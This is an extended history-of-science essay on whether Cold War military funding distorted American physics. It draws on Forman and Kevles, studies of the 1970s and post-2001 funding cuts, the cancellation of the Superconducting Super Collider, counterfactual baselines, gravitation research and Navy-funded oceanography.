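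The new sponsors also had their own aims. The MIT laboratory that switched from studying missile re-entry to studying smog did so with civilian money. Such cases show that funding can change what researchers study, as Forman's argument requires, but not that physicists were returning to the course they would have taken without the military.

If physicists changed subjects after the cuts, that would be good evidence for Forman and against Kevles. If they kept the same subjects, that would be only weak evidence against Forman, because he thought that military money influenced physics partly through skills, equipment and habits, which last longer than a contract. Someone who had spent twenty years on microwaves would probably continue with them after the Navy stopped paying.

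### What Gross and colleagues found

In *Retreating from Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gross and colleagues trace the effects of the cuts on the American research system and find declines in the number of university scientists, in new PhDs and in research output. Early-career scientists who had Defense Department money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry, and some became more likely to patent.

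These findings concern the quantity of people, degrees, research output and patents. The paper's abstract doesn't mention any change in the subjects that scientists studied. The general decline therefore doesn't favor either Forman or Kevles, who agree that defense money made physics grow. Nobody replaced the lost money in full, which counts against the idea that the military had merely displaced other patrons who were ready to pay. But civilian agencies were also short of money in the 1970s, so we can't infer what they would have done in 1950.

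The move of many of these scientists to industry is more revealing, because research there is usually more applied than at a university. If a simple version of the distortion thesis were right, physicists released from military sponsorship should have returned to fundamental questions. The move fits Kevles's account better, since it suggests that the military had been paying for academic research that no other patron would support on the same scale.

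A supporter of Forman could answer that companies hired these people because defense contracts had already taught them practical skills. A historian could check this by comparing defense-funded scientists in different branches. If laser physicists moved to industry much more often than nuclear physicists who had lost similar amounts of funding, their training probably mattered. If the two groups moved at the same rate, the loss of money would be enough to explain the moves.

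Program officers may also have favored young scientists who were already inclined toward industry and would have left anyway. Economists usually test for this by checking whether the two groups behaved alike before the cuts, but people at the start of their careers have little history to compare. The choice of 1970 may matter too, since scientists who kept their contracts through that year's review may have been doing work closer to military needs than the typical grantee of 1965.

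The result most relevant to the dispute over content comes from Gross and colleagues, who conclude that the cuts appear to have reduced "science-linked innovation" in related technologies and narrowed the American lead in fields that the Defense Department had driven. The quoted phrase probably refers to patents that cite scientific papers, since their references include two datasets of such citations. If the American lead shrank more in these fields than elsewhere, military money had helped determine what American scientists were best at. This supports Forman's weaker claim, about which parts of nature Americans studied, though Kevles could accept that claim too.

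However, the American lead in a field can shrink even if no American scientist changes subject. Suppose Americans publish 60 of the 100 important papers in a field each year. If foreign scientists double their output from 40 papers to 80, the American share falls from 60% to 43%, even though the Americans' work has not changed. Western Europe and Japan were expanding their research in these decades, so a historian would need to know how far the American lead fell in fields where the Pentagon had spent little.

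Gross and colleagues also looked at what the military lost, and found that fewer PhDs went into the defense industry. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, science-linked defense patents rose at first and then declined over the long run. A plausible explanation is that scientists leaving universities took their knowledge to defense companies, while the universities trained fewer people to replace them.

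The long-run decline in defense patents counts against the view of physicists such as Jay Orear, who thought that military-sponsored university research was hardly more relevant to the armed services than research funded by the NSF. Either some of the research was useful to the services or the people it trained were. The decline supports Kevles's claim that the state got something real for its money. It doesn't show that the research itself was military in content, because a company building radar could use someone whose thesis was on atomic nuclei.

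### A crisis throughout physics

Other patrons besides the military also cut back. In *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026), Julia Menzel describes deep cuts to federal science under President Nixon and a 15-year crash in American physics, which she considers worse than the one during the Great Depression. Young scientists left the field in large numbers, and in 1973 the theorist Sidney Drell said that physics was "in deep trouble".

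NASA's budget had also been shrinking since the mid-1960s. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) includes recollections from space scientists who began their careers in those years. One, who finished a PhD in 1972, taught high school and worked as a laboratory technician before finding a poorly paid research post. Another, who finished in 1973, recalled that getting funded meant joining an established group and contributing to its leader's project. These are a few memories from half a century later, but they suggest that young scientists were also struggling in a field that relied heavily on NASA.

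Comparing defense-funded scientists with their peers removes part of this problem. If everyone was more likely to leave, only the extra departures among the defense-funded group count as an effect of losing defense money. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and they could apply it to research topics as well as careers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the papers by defense-funded physicists in 1970 were on subjects of military interest, compared with 40% of those by their peers. By 1978 the shares have fallen to 45% and 35%. The estimated effect of losing defense money, in percentage points, is

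(45 − 60) − (35 − 40) = −10

The estimate excludes the 5 points that both groups lost, on the assumption that they reflect a general trend. This is correct if the shared loss had a cause unrelated to military funding, such as students' dislike of the war. But the peers went to the same conferences as their defense-funded colleagues and often took up problems those colleagues had made popular. If a subject went out of fashion throughout physics because its leaders had lost their Navy contracts, some of those 5 points are also an effect of military money and are wrongly excluded.

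This is a serious limitation for Forman's argument, because he thought the military had changed what the whole profession found interesting. Defense agencies supplied nearly all academic physics money in the early 1950s, so hardly any physicists were outside their influence and could serve as a comparison. If the military had affected all physicists' interests equally, and its withdrawal had also changed them equally, the estimate would be zero.

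Competition for grants can also make the effect look too small. Physicists who lost defense contracts applied to the NSF, where they competed with people who had never had one. Some of those people must have lost money as a result. Their careers would then look worse too, so the gap between the two groups would understate the damage.

Another difficulty is that scientists who go into industry often stop publishing, so a study of papers mainly covers those who stayed. If more laser physicists than cosmologists left, university physics would shift toward cosmology even if nobody had changed their mind about what to study. That would be a real change in the content of physics, but it wouldn't show that physicists' interests had changed with the funding.

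### Federal cuts after 2001

Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying cuts that affect one narrow field while neighboring fields keep their money. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) does this with grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It opens with a military example. In 2004 the government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science by 43%, from $214 million to $123 million, and gave the growth of corporate funding as one reason.

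The records list everyone paid from a research grant, and Babina and colleagues linked them to tax records, patents and publications. According to Perlman's slides, also titled *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, a research program counted as cut only if its federal money fell by more than 40% and later returned to its old level, and hadn't changed by more than 20% in either of the two years before the cut. The final sample had 61 programs with such a cut and 210 without. About 1,300 people worked in the affected programs and 16,700 in the others.

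In simplified form, the equation for an outcome y, such as a researcher's number of publications, is

y = β × Post + δ + η + ε

Post equals 1 for a researcher in an affected program after the cut and 0 otherwise, so β is the average effect of the cut. δ allows for lasting differences between project leaders, η for anything that happened to a whole department at one university in a given year, and ε for everything else. Including η keeps a bad year for the whole Michigan physics department from being mistaken for an effect of one lost program. But η would also absorb any change of interests that spread through whole physics departments, so an economist who used this equation on the 1970s would miss it.

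Babina and colleagues found that a funding cut reduced a researcher's publications by about 15%. Most of the lost papers were more basic and more cited. The chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, though other inventors cited the additional patents less. The chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% relative to the average. These effects came from researchers without recent grants, who most needed new money. This pattern is good evidence that the cuts caused the effects.

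The researchers also shifted toward private funding, which rose by 29% in fields that received any, while total funding fell by 14%. That loss of money is about enough to explain the fall in publications, but it doesn't explain the rise in patenting. Babina and colleagues think the main reason for that rise is that companies demand rights to the results, while federal agencies usually don't. More than 40% of the patents assigned to private firms went to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected if researchers and companies had been matched at random.

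This evidence gives some support to Forman's general premise, since the source of the money seems to have affected what researchers produced. But the direction of the effect fits his argument less well, because researchers published less basic work and patented more when federal money fell. If losing defense money had the same effect in the 1970s, military funding had been protecting basic research from funders with more practical aims, much as Geiger's account of the early postwar decades would suggest.

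This result may not apply to 1970. Babina and colleagues combine funding from all federal agencies, so they don't separate military from civilian money. Two of the programs they give as examples are on cardiovascular disease and agriculture, and their publication data come from PubMed, a mainly biomedical database that leaves out much of physics. The fall in publications also occurred entirely among faculty, who made up 16% of the sample. If the affected group had the same mix, it included only about 210 faculty. Patent law was also different in 1970, because universities had no general right to own inventions from federally funded research until Congress granted it in 1980.

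A physicist can study the same crystal before and after a funding cut and patent the result only after the cut, so a change in patenting does not show a change of subject. Babina and colleagues cite two studies of the health sciences, by Myers (2020) and by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), which found that funding and market opportunities had relatively little effect on what researchers studied. If physicists are similar, Kevles is probably right that most established professors were doing physics they wanted to do. A funder could still redirect the field through students, who have not yet settled on a subject, so dissertations may be a better place to look for military influence than professors' later papers.

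### Did the subjects change?

Glantz and Albers examined the subjects of Stanford's defense contracts in 1971. They counted 96 research contracts worth $12.6 million and 15 development contracts worth $1.5 million, and concluded that the Mansfield Amendment "did not significantly affect the nature" of the work. But this was only 15 months after the amendment became law, when most of the contracts predated it and most of the fall in funding was still to come.

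A more useful prediction emerged from the group's interview with three defense research officials in August 1971. It was that without the Defense Department, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support, an agency such as the NSF would probably have paid for different types of projects, and theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. Glantz and Albers endorse this account, which is about as close to Forman's thesis as a patron could come. But the officials had an interest in making their influence sound large, because Congress was demanding that they show military relevance.

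William Spicer, the Stanford physicist who had objected to the Army's description of his semiconductor research, thought the work the Army paid for was no more likely to improve night vision than the work the NSF or NASA supported. If he was right, a civilian agency could have taken over his Army contract without changing the physics.

Historians could test both predictions with lists the armed services drew up in 1970. The Army described its research needs in 51 "military themes", such as "Ceramics for Structural Use", and the Navy and Air Force arranged similar booklets by discipline. The Stanford group used these to match all but six of the university's research contracts to a military objective, although it had to make educated guesses for the Army contracts. A historian could sort American physics dissertations in the same way and track each subject through the decade. If the listed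 subjects shrank much more than unlisted ones that cost about as much to study, that would support Forman. If both shrank alike, the cuts mostly made physics smaller. Foreign dissertations would show whether a subject was declining everywhere because physicists had run out of good problems in it.

Such a study would have to focus on students who chose their topics in the 1970s, because the Pentagon soon tried to regain its place at universities. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, a hostile account, describes how George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, led the effort while scientists were scrambling for funds. It also reports that the Pentagon had worried about losing control over long-term research. If so, Pentagon officials agreed with Forman that military funding had given them some control over that research.

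## What did physics lose when the Cold War ended?

Federal funding for physics declined through the 1970s but rose again under President Reagan, who increased defense spending and started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In October 1993, Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that was the largest basic-science project anyone had attempted.

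The 1990s are a better test than the 1970s of how much the Cold War had supported physics that the military didn't need. Physicists lost military contracts in the 1970s, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued until the 1990s.

### The memory of the bomb

In *Good-bye to the SSC*, Kevles describes American physicists after Hiroshima as "a kind of secular establishment". They got public money largely on faith and faced little political control. In return, they gave the state military advice, new technology and trained people.

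Particle physicists could also point to the atomic bomb. Nuclear physics had once seemed impractical, so particle physics might also prove unexpectedly useful. Kevles compares the funding to an insurance policy. If physicists found something important to national security, the United States would know about it before the Soviet Union did.

A government that funds physics as insurance against surprise has little reason to tell physicists what to study, because nobody knows where the surprise will come from. But it has a reason to stay ahead of its rival. Without a rival, the insurance is worth much less, and so are national prestige and a reserve of trained people.

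### What the Super Collider was for

In 1983 American particle physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). It was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and smash them together with a total energy of 40 trillion electron volts. The most powerful American accelerator, at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) near Chicago, was then being upgraded to give each proton one trillion electron volts.

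The physicists mainly wanted to find the Higgs boson. According to their theory, electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, are a single force at very high energies. They suspected that a field filling all of space separates the two forces and gives particles their mass. The Higgs boson would be evidence of this field. Physicists wanted a large margin of collision energy because nobody knew how heavy the boson was, and because the quarks and other constituents of a proton share its energy, which leaves only about a tenth of the energy in a collision to make new particles.

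The collider's supporters worried more about Europe than about the Soviet Union. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was overtaking the Americans, and the Reagan administration wanted to regain the lead. Supporters also promised cancer treatment, better superconductors and thousands of jobs. More than half the states took steps to compete for the site. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's accelerators, chose Waxahachie, Texas, in November 1988, and the state promised $1 billion.

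### The rising cost and the votes

The Department of Energy's cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider grew from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1993). Much of the increase came from design changes, including larger magnets and a more powerful injector, the set of smaller accelerators that feeds protons into the main ring. These changes made physicists more confident of reaching the planned energy but added $2 billion, according to a review in *Physics Today* (2016).

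GAO pointed out in June 1993 that the $8.25 billion figure left out $1.2 billion that the department expected others to pay. President Clinton also wanted to spread construction over three more years, which would lower annual spending but add at least $1.6 billion to the total. Together, these amounts come to just over $11 billion, in line with GAO's own estimate.

Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian, gives the House vote of 1989, and Kevles gives the later ones:

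| House vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| June 1992 | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| June 1993 | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| October 1993 | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The Senate saved the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992 and voted 57 to 42 to keep it in September 1993, but its supporters gave up after the House voted against it on October 19. Two days later, negotiators from both chambers agreed to end the project. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that they redirected the year's $640 million in construction money to shutting it down. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and workers had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel.

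### Kevles on why Congress ended it

Kevles thinks the collider failed mainly because it had lost its connection with national security. Senator John Warner had asked GAO about the machine's defense benefits. GAO found that it would have no direct defense benefits, though its discoveries or technology might turn out to be useful, according to AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993). Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the collider if the country were competing scientifically with a power like the Soviet Union, but "we face no such threat".

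Without this protection, the collider had to compete like any other public project. Most of the large contracts had gone to five states, so most members of Congress had little local reason to support it. Conservatives who wanted to cut the deficit voted against it, as did liberals who objected to paying for it while social programs were being cut. Kevles calls the project "a creature of Cold War conservatism", and its supporters in the House tended to be members who also voted for the Strategic Defense Initiative.

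The voting pattern supports his view, but members could also have favored both programs because they liked high-technology contracts. The collider's leading defender in the Senate, J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. He had opposed the collider until a company agreed to make its magnets in his state.

Johnston blamed the 113 new House members elected in 1992, who had promised to cut spending. Kevles shows that this can't be the main explanation, because returning members voted against the collider by 200 to 111. The biggest loss of support had come earlier, between 1989 and June 1992. The Soviet Union collapsed in those years, but the cost also rose by billions, a recession began, and the foreign money that two presidents had promised failed to appear, so we can't tell from the dates alone which cause mattered most.

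A 1990 budget law made things worse by limiting defense and domestic spending separately and barring Congress from moving savings from one to the other. Any money the Pentagon saved because the Cold War had ended could not go to the collider.

Kevles compares the cancellation with cuts to the earth sciences a century earlier. After the Civil War, the federal government paid generously for geology and related research because it wanted to settle the West. In the depression of the 1890s, conservatives and populists together cut this funding sharply. By then the frontier had closed, so the research no longer served one of the government's main goals. Hard times prompted the cuts in both cases, but the science had already lost its political purpose.

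### Management, foreign partners and other physicists

The fullest history of the project is *Tunnel Visions* (2015), by Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb. *The great high-energy write-off*, a review by Robinson (2015), lists the five main causes the book gives for the project's cancellation. The first is the end of the Cold War, after which the Clinton administration favored fields such as genetics and climate science. The others are the failure to attract foreign partners, the choice of Texas, poor management and the rising cost, which Robinson considers probably the most damaging. The book therefore doesn't contradict Kevles, but it gives much more weight to decisions by the project's leaders.

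*Tunnel Visions* estimates that building at Fermilab would have saved about $2 billion, because equipment and experienced staff were already there. In Texas the managers had to assemble a laboratory from nothing. They hired many engineers from defense companies, which were shrinking as the Cold War ended. Riordan describes clashes between these engineers and the physicists, who had started the project without the cost-control system standard on large military contracts. The managers did not get such a system working until after 1992, by which time the project had a bad reputation in Congress.

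Foreign governments had little reason to pay for a machine that Reagan had promoted as a way to restore American leadership. The plan called for $1.7 billion from abroad, but by 1992 only India had pledged anything, $50 million in equipment and services. In early 1993 the energy secretary wanted Clinton to send Japan a letter asking for $1 billion. Riordan found a memo showing that the National Security Council supported the collider but strongly opposed sending the letter. Its staff feared Japan would conclude that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. So the end of the Cold War also hurt the collider by giving national-security officials a higher priority for Japanese money.

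Other physicists had been attacking the collider since the late 1980s. Philip Anderson, a solid-state theorist, told Congress that his field had produced far more economic benefit per dollar than particle physics. He also said that particle physics received about ten times as much federal money per physicist as other fields. When the collider's supporters credited accelerators with magnetic resonance imaging, Nicolaas Bloembergen replied that the technique would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed". Long-standing resentment of particle physicists' prestige made the dispute more bitter, but the budget law also gave other physicists good reason to fear for their grants.

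Particle physicists had many allies too. In June 1992, 40 physicists, including 21 Nobel laureates, wrote to President Bush and to House members who had turned against the collider. Physics Today reports that 2,032 other scientists joined them within three weeks. Such a letter might once have been enough, but by 1992 members of Congress could answer it by quoting other Nobel laureates.

Riordan concludes that the collider was too large for one country and that a smaller one at Fermilab would probably have survived. The space station's survival gives some support to the first point, because the station cost more than the collider and had no stronger military purpose, but it had foreign partners. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that the House spared the station by a single vote in the same week that it rejected the collider by 130. Kevles explains why the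 collider had become vulnerable, but its cost and management problems better explain why Congress canceled it and kept paying for other particle physics.

### The job market of the 1990s

The cancellation worsened an existing shortage of jobs. Kirby and Czujko (1993) estimated in *The Physics Job Market* that universities, national laboratories and industry had about 800 openings for PhD physicists in 1992, while at least 1,150 new PhDs entered the American job market. Physics Today (1992) reported that Amherst College received 800 applications after one open-ended advertisement. By 1994 there were about 750 openings for 1,450 new PhDs, and 12% of the class of 1993 had been unemployed around graduation, according to *Job Market Grows Bleaker* (APS News, 1995).

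Cuts at the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories were only one cause of the poor job market for physicists. Kirby and Czujko also list the recession, cuts at companies such as IBM and AT&T, and competition from experienced physicists who had left the former Soviet Union. Graduate schools had also expanded during the Reagan years. Kaiser recounts that the NSF had forecast a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010 without considering how many jobs there would be. Like similar warnings in the 1950s, the forecast helped bring in federal money, some of which paid for fellowships.

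*Declines in U.S. Doctorate Awards in Physics and Engineering* (Hill 2002) reports that physics doctorates fell 22%, from 1,548 in 1994 to 1,205 in 2000. Kaiser puts the total fall at 26% by 2002, compared with 10% for science and engineering as a whole. Physics doctorates had again fallen more than those in most fields, though much less than the 47% they fell after 1970.

The end of the Cold War does not explain all of the decline in physics doctorates. Chinese citizens earned 292 in 1994 and 109 in 2000, which accounts for about half of the decline. Doctorates earned by Americans fell by 21%, from 789 to 622, so the job shortage may well have discouraged them. But the number of Americans applying to graduate school in physics was still falling after jobs came back. Kirby and Czujko (2001), in *The Physics Job Market*, found that fewer than 2% of new PhDs were unemployed six months after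 their degrees, mainly because industry was hiring. Some potential applicants had probably found better-paid careers in computing.

### Which fields kept their funding

Federal funding for physics research fell 24.6% between fiscal 1993 and 1999, according to AIP's *Report Quantifies Precipitous Decline in Federal Physics Research Funding* (2001). Over the same period, funding rose for biology and medicine, computer science and oceanography, according to the National Research Council's *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001). The Defense Department had cut funding for several fields, including mathematics and physics. The Council found that other agencies more than made up the loss in mathematics, but not in physics, chemistry or electrical engineering.

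By 1993–95, the Defense Department was no longer the largest funder of university physics. It supplied 12.3% of federal money for academic physics, while the Department of Energy supplied 40.8%, according to AIP's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (1996). If we count the Department of Energy as a defense agency, as Forman counted the AEC, the defense share was still 53%. Deciding which agencies to count as defense had become a much more serious problem than it was in 1954.

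The Pentagon also began cutting its funding of the physical sciences before the Cold War ended. According to a status report on SpaceRef, this funding fell steadily from fiscal 1983 and had dropped almost threefold by 2000. The growth in physics funding under Reagan must therefore have come largely from other agencies, or from missile-defense money that the Pentagon did not count as physical science research.

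Kevles notes that Congress kept up substantial funding for many areas of basic physics and even approved several new particle physics projects in the year it canceled the collider. Its members still saw physics as a source of innovation. But policymakers now favored what they called "strategic" research, which they expected to help the economy or deal with environmental change. Kevles says that physics had been "disestablished," meaning that physicists had to compete for money like any other interest group.

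### Size and content

The loss of the collider is good evidence that Cold War rivalry had sustained the size of American particle physics, but weaker evidence about whether it had determined which questions physicists studied. In 1996, five years after the Soviet collapse, CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider, with a planned energy of 14 trillion electron volts. More than 20 countries backed it, including the United States, and in 2012 physicists there announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The question American physicists had wanted to answer in Texas was evidently interesting enough to attract money without a superpower rivalry.

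Politics did influence the design of the American machine. Riordan thinks its energy of 40 trillion electron volts was mainly a political choice, because a smaller collider would have been too close to what CERN could build. That competition was with Western Europe, an American ally. Physicists also had a scientific argument for the larger machine, because they didn't know in the 1980s that the Higgs boson was light enough to find at a lower energy.

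The Cold War rivalry may have had more influence on the balance between branches of physics. If it was part of the reason particle physicists received ten times as much money per person, it enlarged the least practical branch, as some officials had feared during the debate over the Stanford accelerator.

Military needs were only one source of the pull toward applications that Forman described. As the Cold War ended, the new emphasis on strategic research increased the pressure on physicists to be useful, which should have fallen if it had come only from military needs. Anderson had already complained to the Senate in 1989 about programmed research with "deliverables", which he blamed on a misunderstood idea of economic competitiveness.

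## Distorted compared with what?

Anyone who claims that military money distorted American physics is comparing the physics Americans did after 1940 with the physics they would have done under other funding. Nobody can observe that alternative, so historians have to estimate it from something they can observe. Kevles objected to the word "distortion" because he doubted there was a true physics to measure against. But the comparison requires only a counterfactual baseline, which is a plausible account of what physicists would have done if someone else had been paying.

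### False answers and chosen questions

"Distortion" could mean that physicists got false answers, or that they got true answers to questions that suited the military. Forman's complaint was about the questions. The philosopher Ian Hacking made the same distinction in *Weapons Research and the Form of Scientific Knowledge* (1986), which took its history of the laser from a draft of Forman's article. In his introduction to a reprint of the essay in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking called it "stupid" to think that opponents of the military would have got different answers to the same questions.

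Still, true answers can mislead if some of them stay hidden. Watkins and Ohnesorge compare military secrecy to drug companies' habit of leaving some trial results unpublished. Every published trial may be honest, but doctors who read only those trials can overestimate how well a drug works.

A funder can also give scientists a reason to defend a doubtful claim. Watkins and Ohnesorge describe an administrator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who, to keep his research program relevant, promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed and disputed or ignored evidence that seafloor movements might make this unsafe. No comparable case has turned up in the history of the maser or particle physics, so for American physics the dispute is still about which questions physicists asked.

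### Possible baselines

American physics in 1938 is the easiest baseline to describe, but industry already funded some of it, so it was hardly free of practical aims. The field was also changing quickly. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so American physicists would have done different research in the 1940s whoever paid them. A historian who starts from 1938 therefore has to predict where physics was heading, which is much harder than describing the field as it was that year.

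American physics could also be compared with physics in other countries. The number of doctorates awarded abroad is useful for judging how far the Cold War increased the demand for physicists, but the content of research is harder to compare because physicists abroad read American journals and often took up the problems Americans were working on. West Germany and Japan had little military research after the war, but they were also rebuilding their cities and universities, so any difference from American physics might just reflect a lack of money.

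The Soviet maser is the closest foreign comparison to Forman's case. According to MEPhI's *Laser Beams*, an account from a Moscow university, Basov and Prokhorov's group and Townes's group at Columbia developed the device simultaneously. This suggests a common cause, most likely the microwave spectroscopy that both groups practiced, and so supports Forman's argument. But the Soviet Union had also militarized its physics, so the comparison can't show how physics would have developed without military patronage. The two groups understood the maser differently, so their patrons evidently didn't determine how physicists thought about it, though they may have helped ensure that someone built one.

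A historian could instead compare physics with a science that the military mostly ignored. Hacking's example is molecular biology, whose founders had very little money from anyone at first and whose later growth depended on civilian funding. It shows that a science could flourish after 1945 without the armed services, but not that particle physics could have, since accelerators cost far more than early molecular biology did. The two sciences also affected each other. Donald Glaser won a Nobel Prize for inventing the bubble chamber, a particle detector, but so disliked its effect on daily work in physics that he moved to molecular biology. If changes in physics drove people into biology, biology is not an independent standard for judging physics.

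One could also ask whether physicists got to do what they wanted. Their wishes in 1955 can't serve as evidence against Forman, because he thought the money had changed what physicists wanted. Their wishes in 1938 would avoid that problem, but we would again have to predict how physics would have developed from there.

The last possibility is to compare the actual budget with the best possible one. People make this comparison when they say the country should have spent the money on curing diseases or cleaning up lakes, and Philip Anderson made it when he told Congress that solid-state physics produced more benefit per dollar than particle physics. But people disagree about what science is for, and in 1950 nobody knew which research would pay off. Every patron, including the National Science Foundation, also falls short of this standard. To show that the military was a worse patron than a civilian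 agency, a critic would have to estimate how far short each would have fallen.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what a verdict depends on. Suppose a country spends 100 on physics, of which 80 goes to fundamental work. Military money then raises the budget 25-fold, to 2,500, while the fundamental share falls from 80% to 30%. The 25-fold growth is roughly Forman's figure for 1938 to 1953, but the shares are made up. Fundamental work now receives

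0.30 × 2,500 = 750

This is about 9.4 times the original 80, although the share has fallen by more than half. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the military.

If civilian patrons had kept the old 80% share for fundamental work and increased the budget by a factor g, that work would have received 80 × g, which equals 750 when g is about 9.4. Military funding therefore left fundamental physics with more money than it would otherwise have had if civilian funding would have grown by less than that factor, and with less if it would have grown by more.

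| Growth of civilian funding | Fundamental work under civilian patrons | Fundamental work under military patrons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | about 180 | 750 |
| 9.4-fold | about 750 | 750 |
| 25-fold | 2,000 | 750 |

Growth of 9.4-fold over 15 years is about 16% a year. The first row shows what would have happened if civilian funding had grown only as fast as the number of American physics doctorates did before the war, when that number doubled about every 13 years. On that assumption, the military was very good for fundamental physics. People who treat the fall in the share as a loss are making the assumption in the last row, often without noticing.

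The real value of g was probably well below 25, since Congress gave the NSF little money at first and civilian agencies replaced only part of the military money lost in the 1970s. But the NSF's early budget is a poor guide to what Congress would have paid without military and AEC funding, because members knew that the Navy and the AEC were already supporting physics. The atomic bomb had also made physicists famous, and Congress might have given a civilian agency more money out of gratitude. Growth of 9.4-fold seems high for civilian funding, but it isn't absurd.

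The answer also depends on whether we count money or people. Suppose the number of physicists grows only fourfold, from 100 to 400, while the share doing fundamental work falls from 80% to 30% as before. There are then 120 fundamental physicists instead of 80. Civilian patrons who kept the share at 80% could have matched that by increasing the profession by only half, to 150. Equipment is expensive, so spending can rise much faster than the number of physicists. Money may be the better measure in particle physics, where an experiment needs an accelerator, but counting people makes more sense for the foundations of quantum mechanics, which a theorist can study with very little equipment.

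Nobody can put real shares into this calculation without first deciding which physics was fundamental, and physicists disagreed about that. But the example rules out the common argument that fundamental physics must have suffered if the applied share went up.

### Gravitation and its private patrons

In the early 1950s few physicists worked on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, said that to keep up with the field "you only had to know what your six best friends were doing". The military had no obvious use for the subject, but that may not be why so few physicists worked on it.

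However, the neglect of gravitational physics began before the Cold War. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* surveys the subject from 1915 and finds that experiments on gravity became much more common only in the late 1950s, when defense money was plentiful. Dicke's group took money from the Army and the Navy. Gravitational physics did better under military patronage than it had before the war.

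Gravity research also had stranger patrons. *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference* (Rickles, 2021) summarizes research by Rickles and David Kaiser on the field's private funding. Roger Babson, a wealthy financier, partly blamed gravity for the drowning of two relatives. He set up the Gravity Research Foundation, which offered a $1,000 prize for essays about anti-gravity. Bryce DeWitt, a young physicist who could pursue gravity only as a hobby, wrote an entry in one evening. He explained that general relativity made anti-gravity impossible and that looking for it was a waste of time, but added that gravity was poorly understood because nobody paid for research on it.

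The foundation's vice-president sent the essay to people who might help. The following year's winners, Richard Arnowitt and Stanley Deser, submitted a hoax suggesting that gravity could be turned into nuclear energy, which attracted military and industrial interest. Agnew Bahnson, who owned an air-conditioning company and hoped to build an anti-gravity machine, then offered DeWitt a research post without teaching duties. DeWitt ignored him until the Princeton physicist John Wheeler urged him to consider the offer. This led to the Institute of Field Physics at the University of North Carolina, which was incorporated in September 1955 and stated in its publicity that its work had nothing to do with anti-gravity.

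The institute's conference at Chapel Hill in 1957 brought together physicists from 11 nations, including Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson. It helped persuade physicists that gravitational waves were real, which led to the long experimental search that detected them. It also helped establish quantum gravity, the attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, as a field.

Private patrons were no more disinterested than the Navy. Babson and Bahnson wanted flying machines but paid for theory because physicists persuaded them to. Their story resembles Kevles's account of the physicists and the state, except that Bahnson never got anything he could use. It also suggests that a patron's goal matters less when the patron can't tell whether the research serves it. A Navy program officer knew much more about microwaves than Bahnson did about gravity, so the officer was better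 able to steer the research.

Rickles thinks gravitational research would have been set back by decades without this odd combination of people. That seems too strong. Wheeler had already turned to gravitation, and according to the history of Dicke's work, the new experiments owed much to advances in technology, which didn't depend on Bahnson. The DeWitts also raised money from the NSF, the Air Force and the Navy once the institute existed. Private patrons probably made the revival happen sooner and gave quantum gravity a larger place in it, but it would have been delayed by decades without them only if nobody else had supported the field while Dicke's experiments were producing results. At least two of the armed services did support it, and Rickles himself thinks they did so partly because the bomb had made them wonder what physicists would find next.

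### Oceanography under the Navy

Oceanography is easier to judge because one military patron dominated it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* reports that American oceanographers before the war were obscure and poorly funded. They worked mostly in shallow coastal waters and trailed the Norwegians, British and Germans. The Office of Naval Research then became the field's only American patron for several decades. Naomi Oreskes used the records of the three main institutions to find out what difference the Navy's funding made.

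Navy funding affected what oceanographers noticed. Sonar operators had trouble because sound bends in the thermocline, a layer where the water's temperature changes quickly with depth, so the Navy paid for research on this layer. That research contributed to the Stommel–Arons model, an influential model of how deep water circulates. Oreskes thinks the Navy drew attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone else had ignored. Without the Navy, oceanographers would probably have known less about it, so in this case the Navy's interests shaped the science by adding to it.

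Marine biology, which had little to do with submarines, got much less attention. This became a problem when military funding fell and oceanographers, looking for new work, proposed to measure the ocean's warming by sending loud pulses of sound across it, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. The oceanographers had no good answer, because hardly anyone had studied the question. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that the same lack of research had let the Navy avoid learning what its own equipment did to underwater life. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives another example. Scientists first photographed a live giant squid underwater in 2004, and the article suggests they could have done so much sooner.

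Whether the Navy caused this ignorance again depends on the baseline. If marine biologists would have had no more money without the Navy, then the Navy didn't cause their lack of funds. Oreskes would have a stronger case if Navy money drew students and ships away from biology, or if civilian agencies stayed out because the Navy was already funding the field. Some of this plausibly happened, since oceanography had only three large institutions. But if the field had stayed as small and poor as it was before the war, probably no one would have been sent to look for giant squid either.

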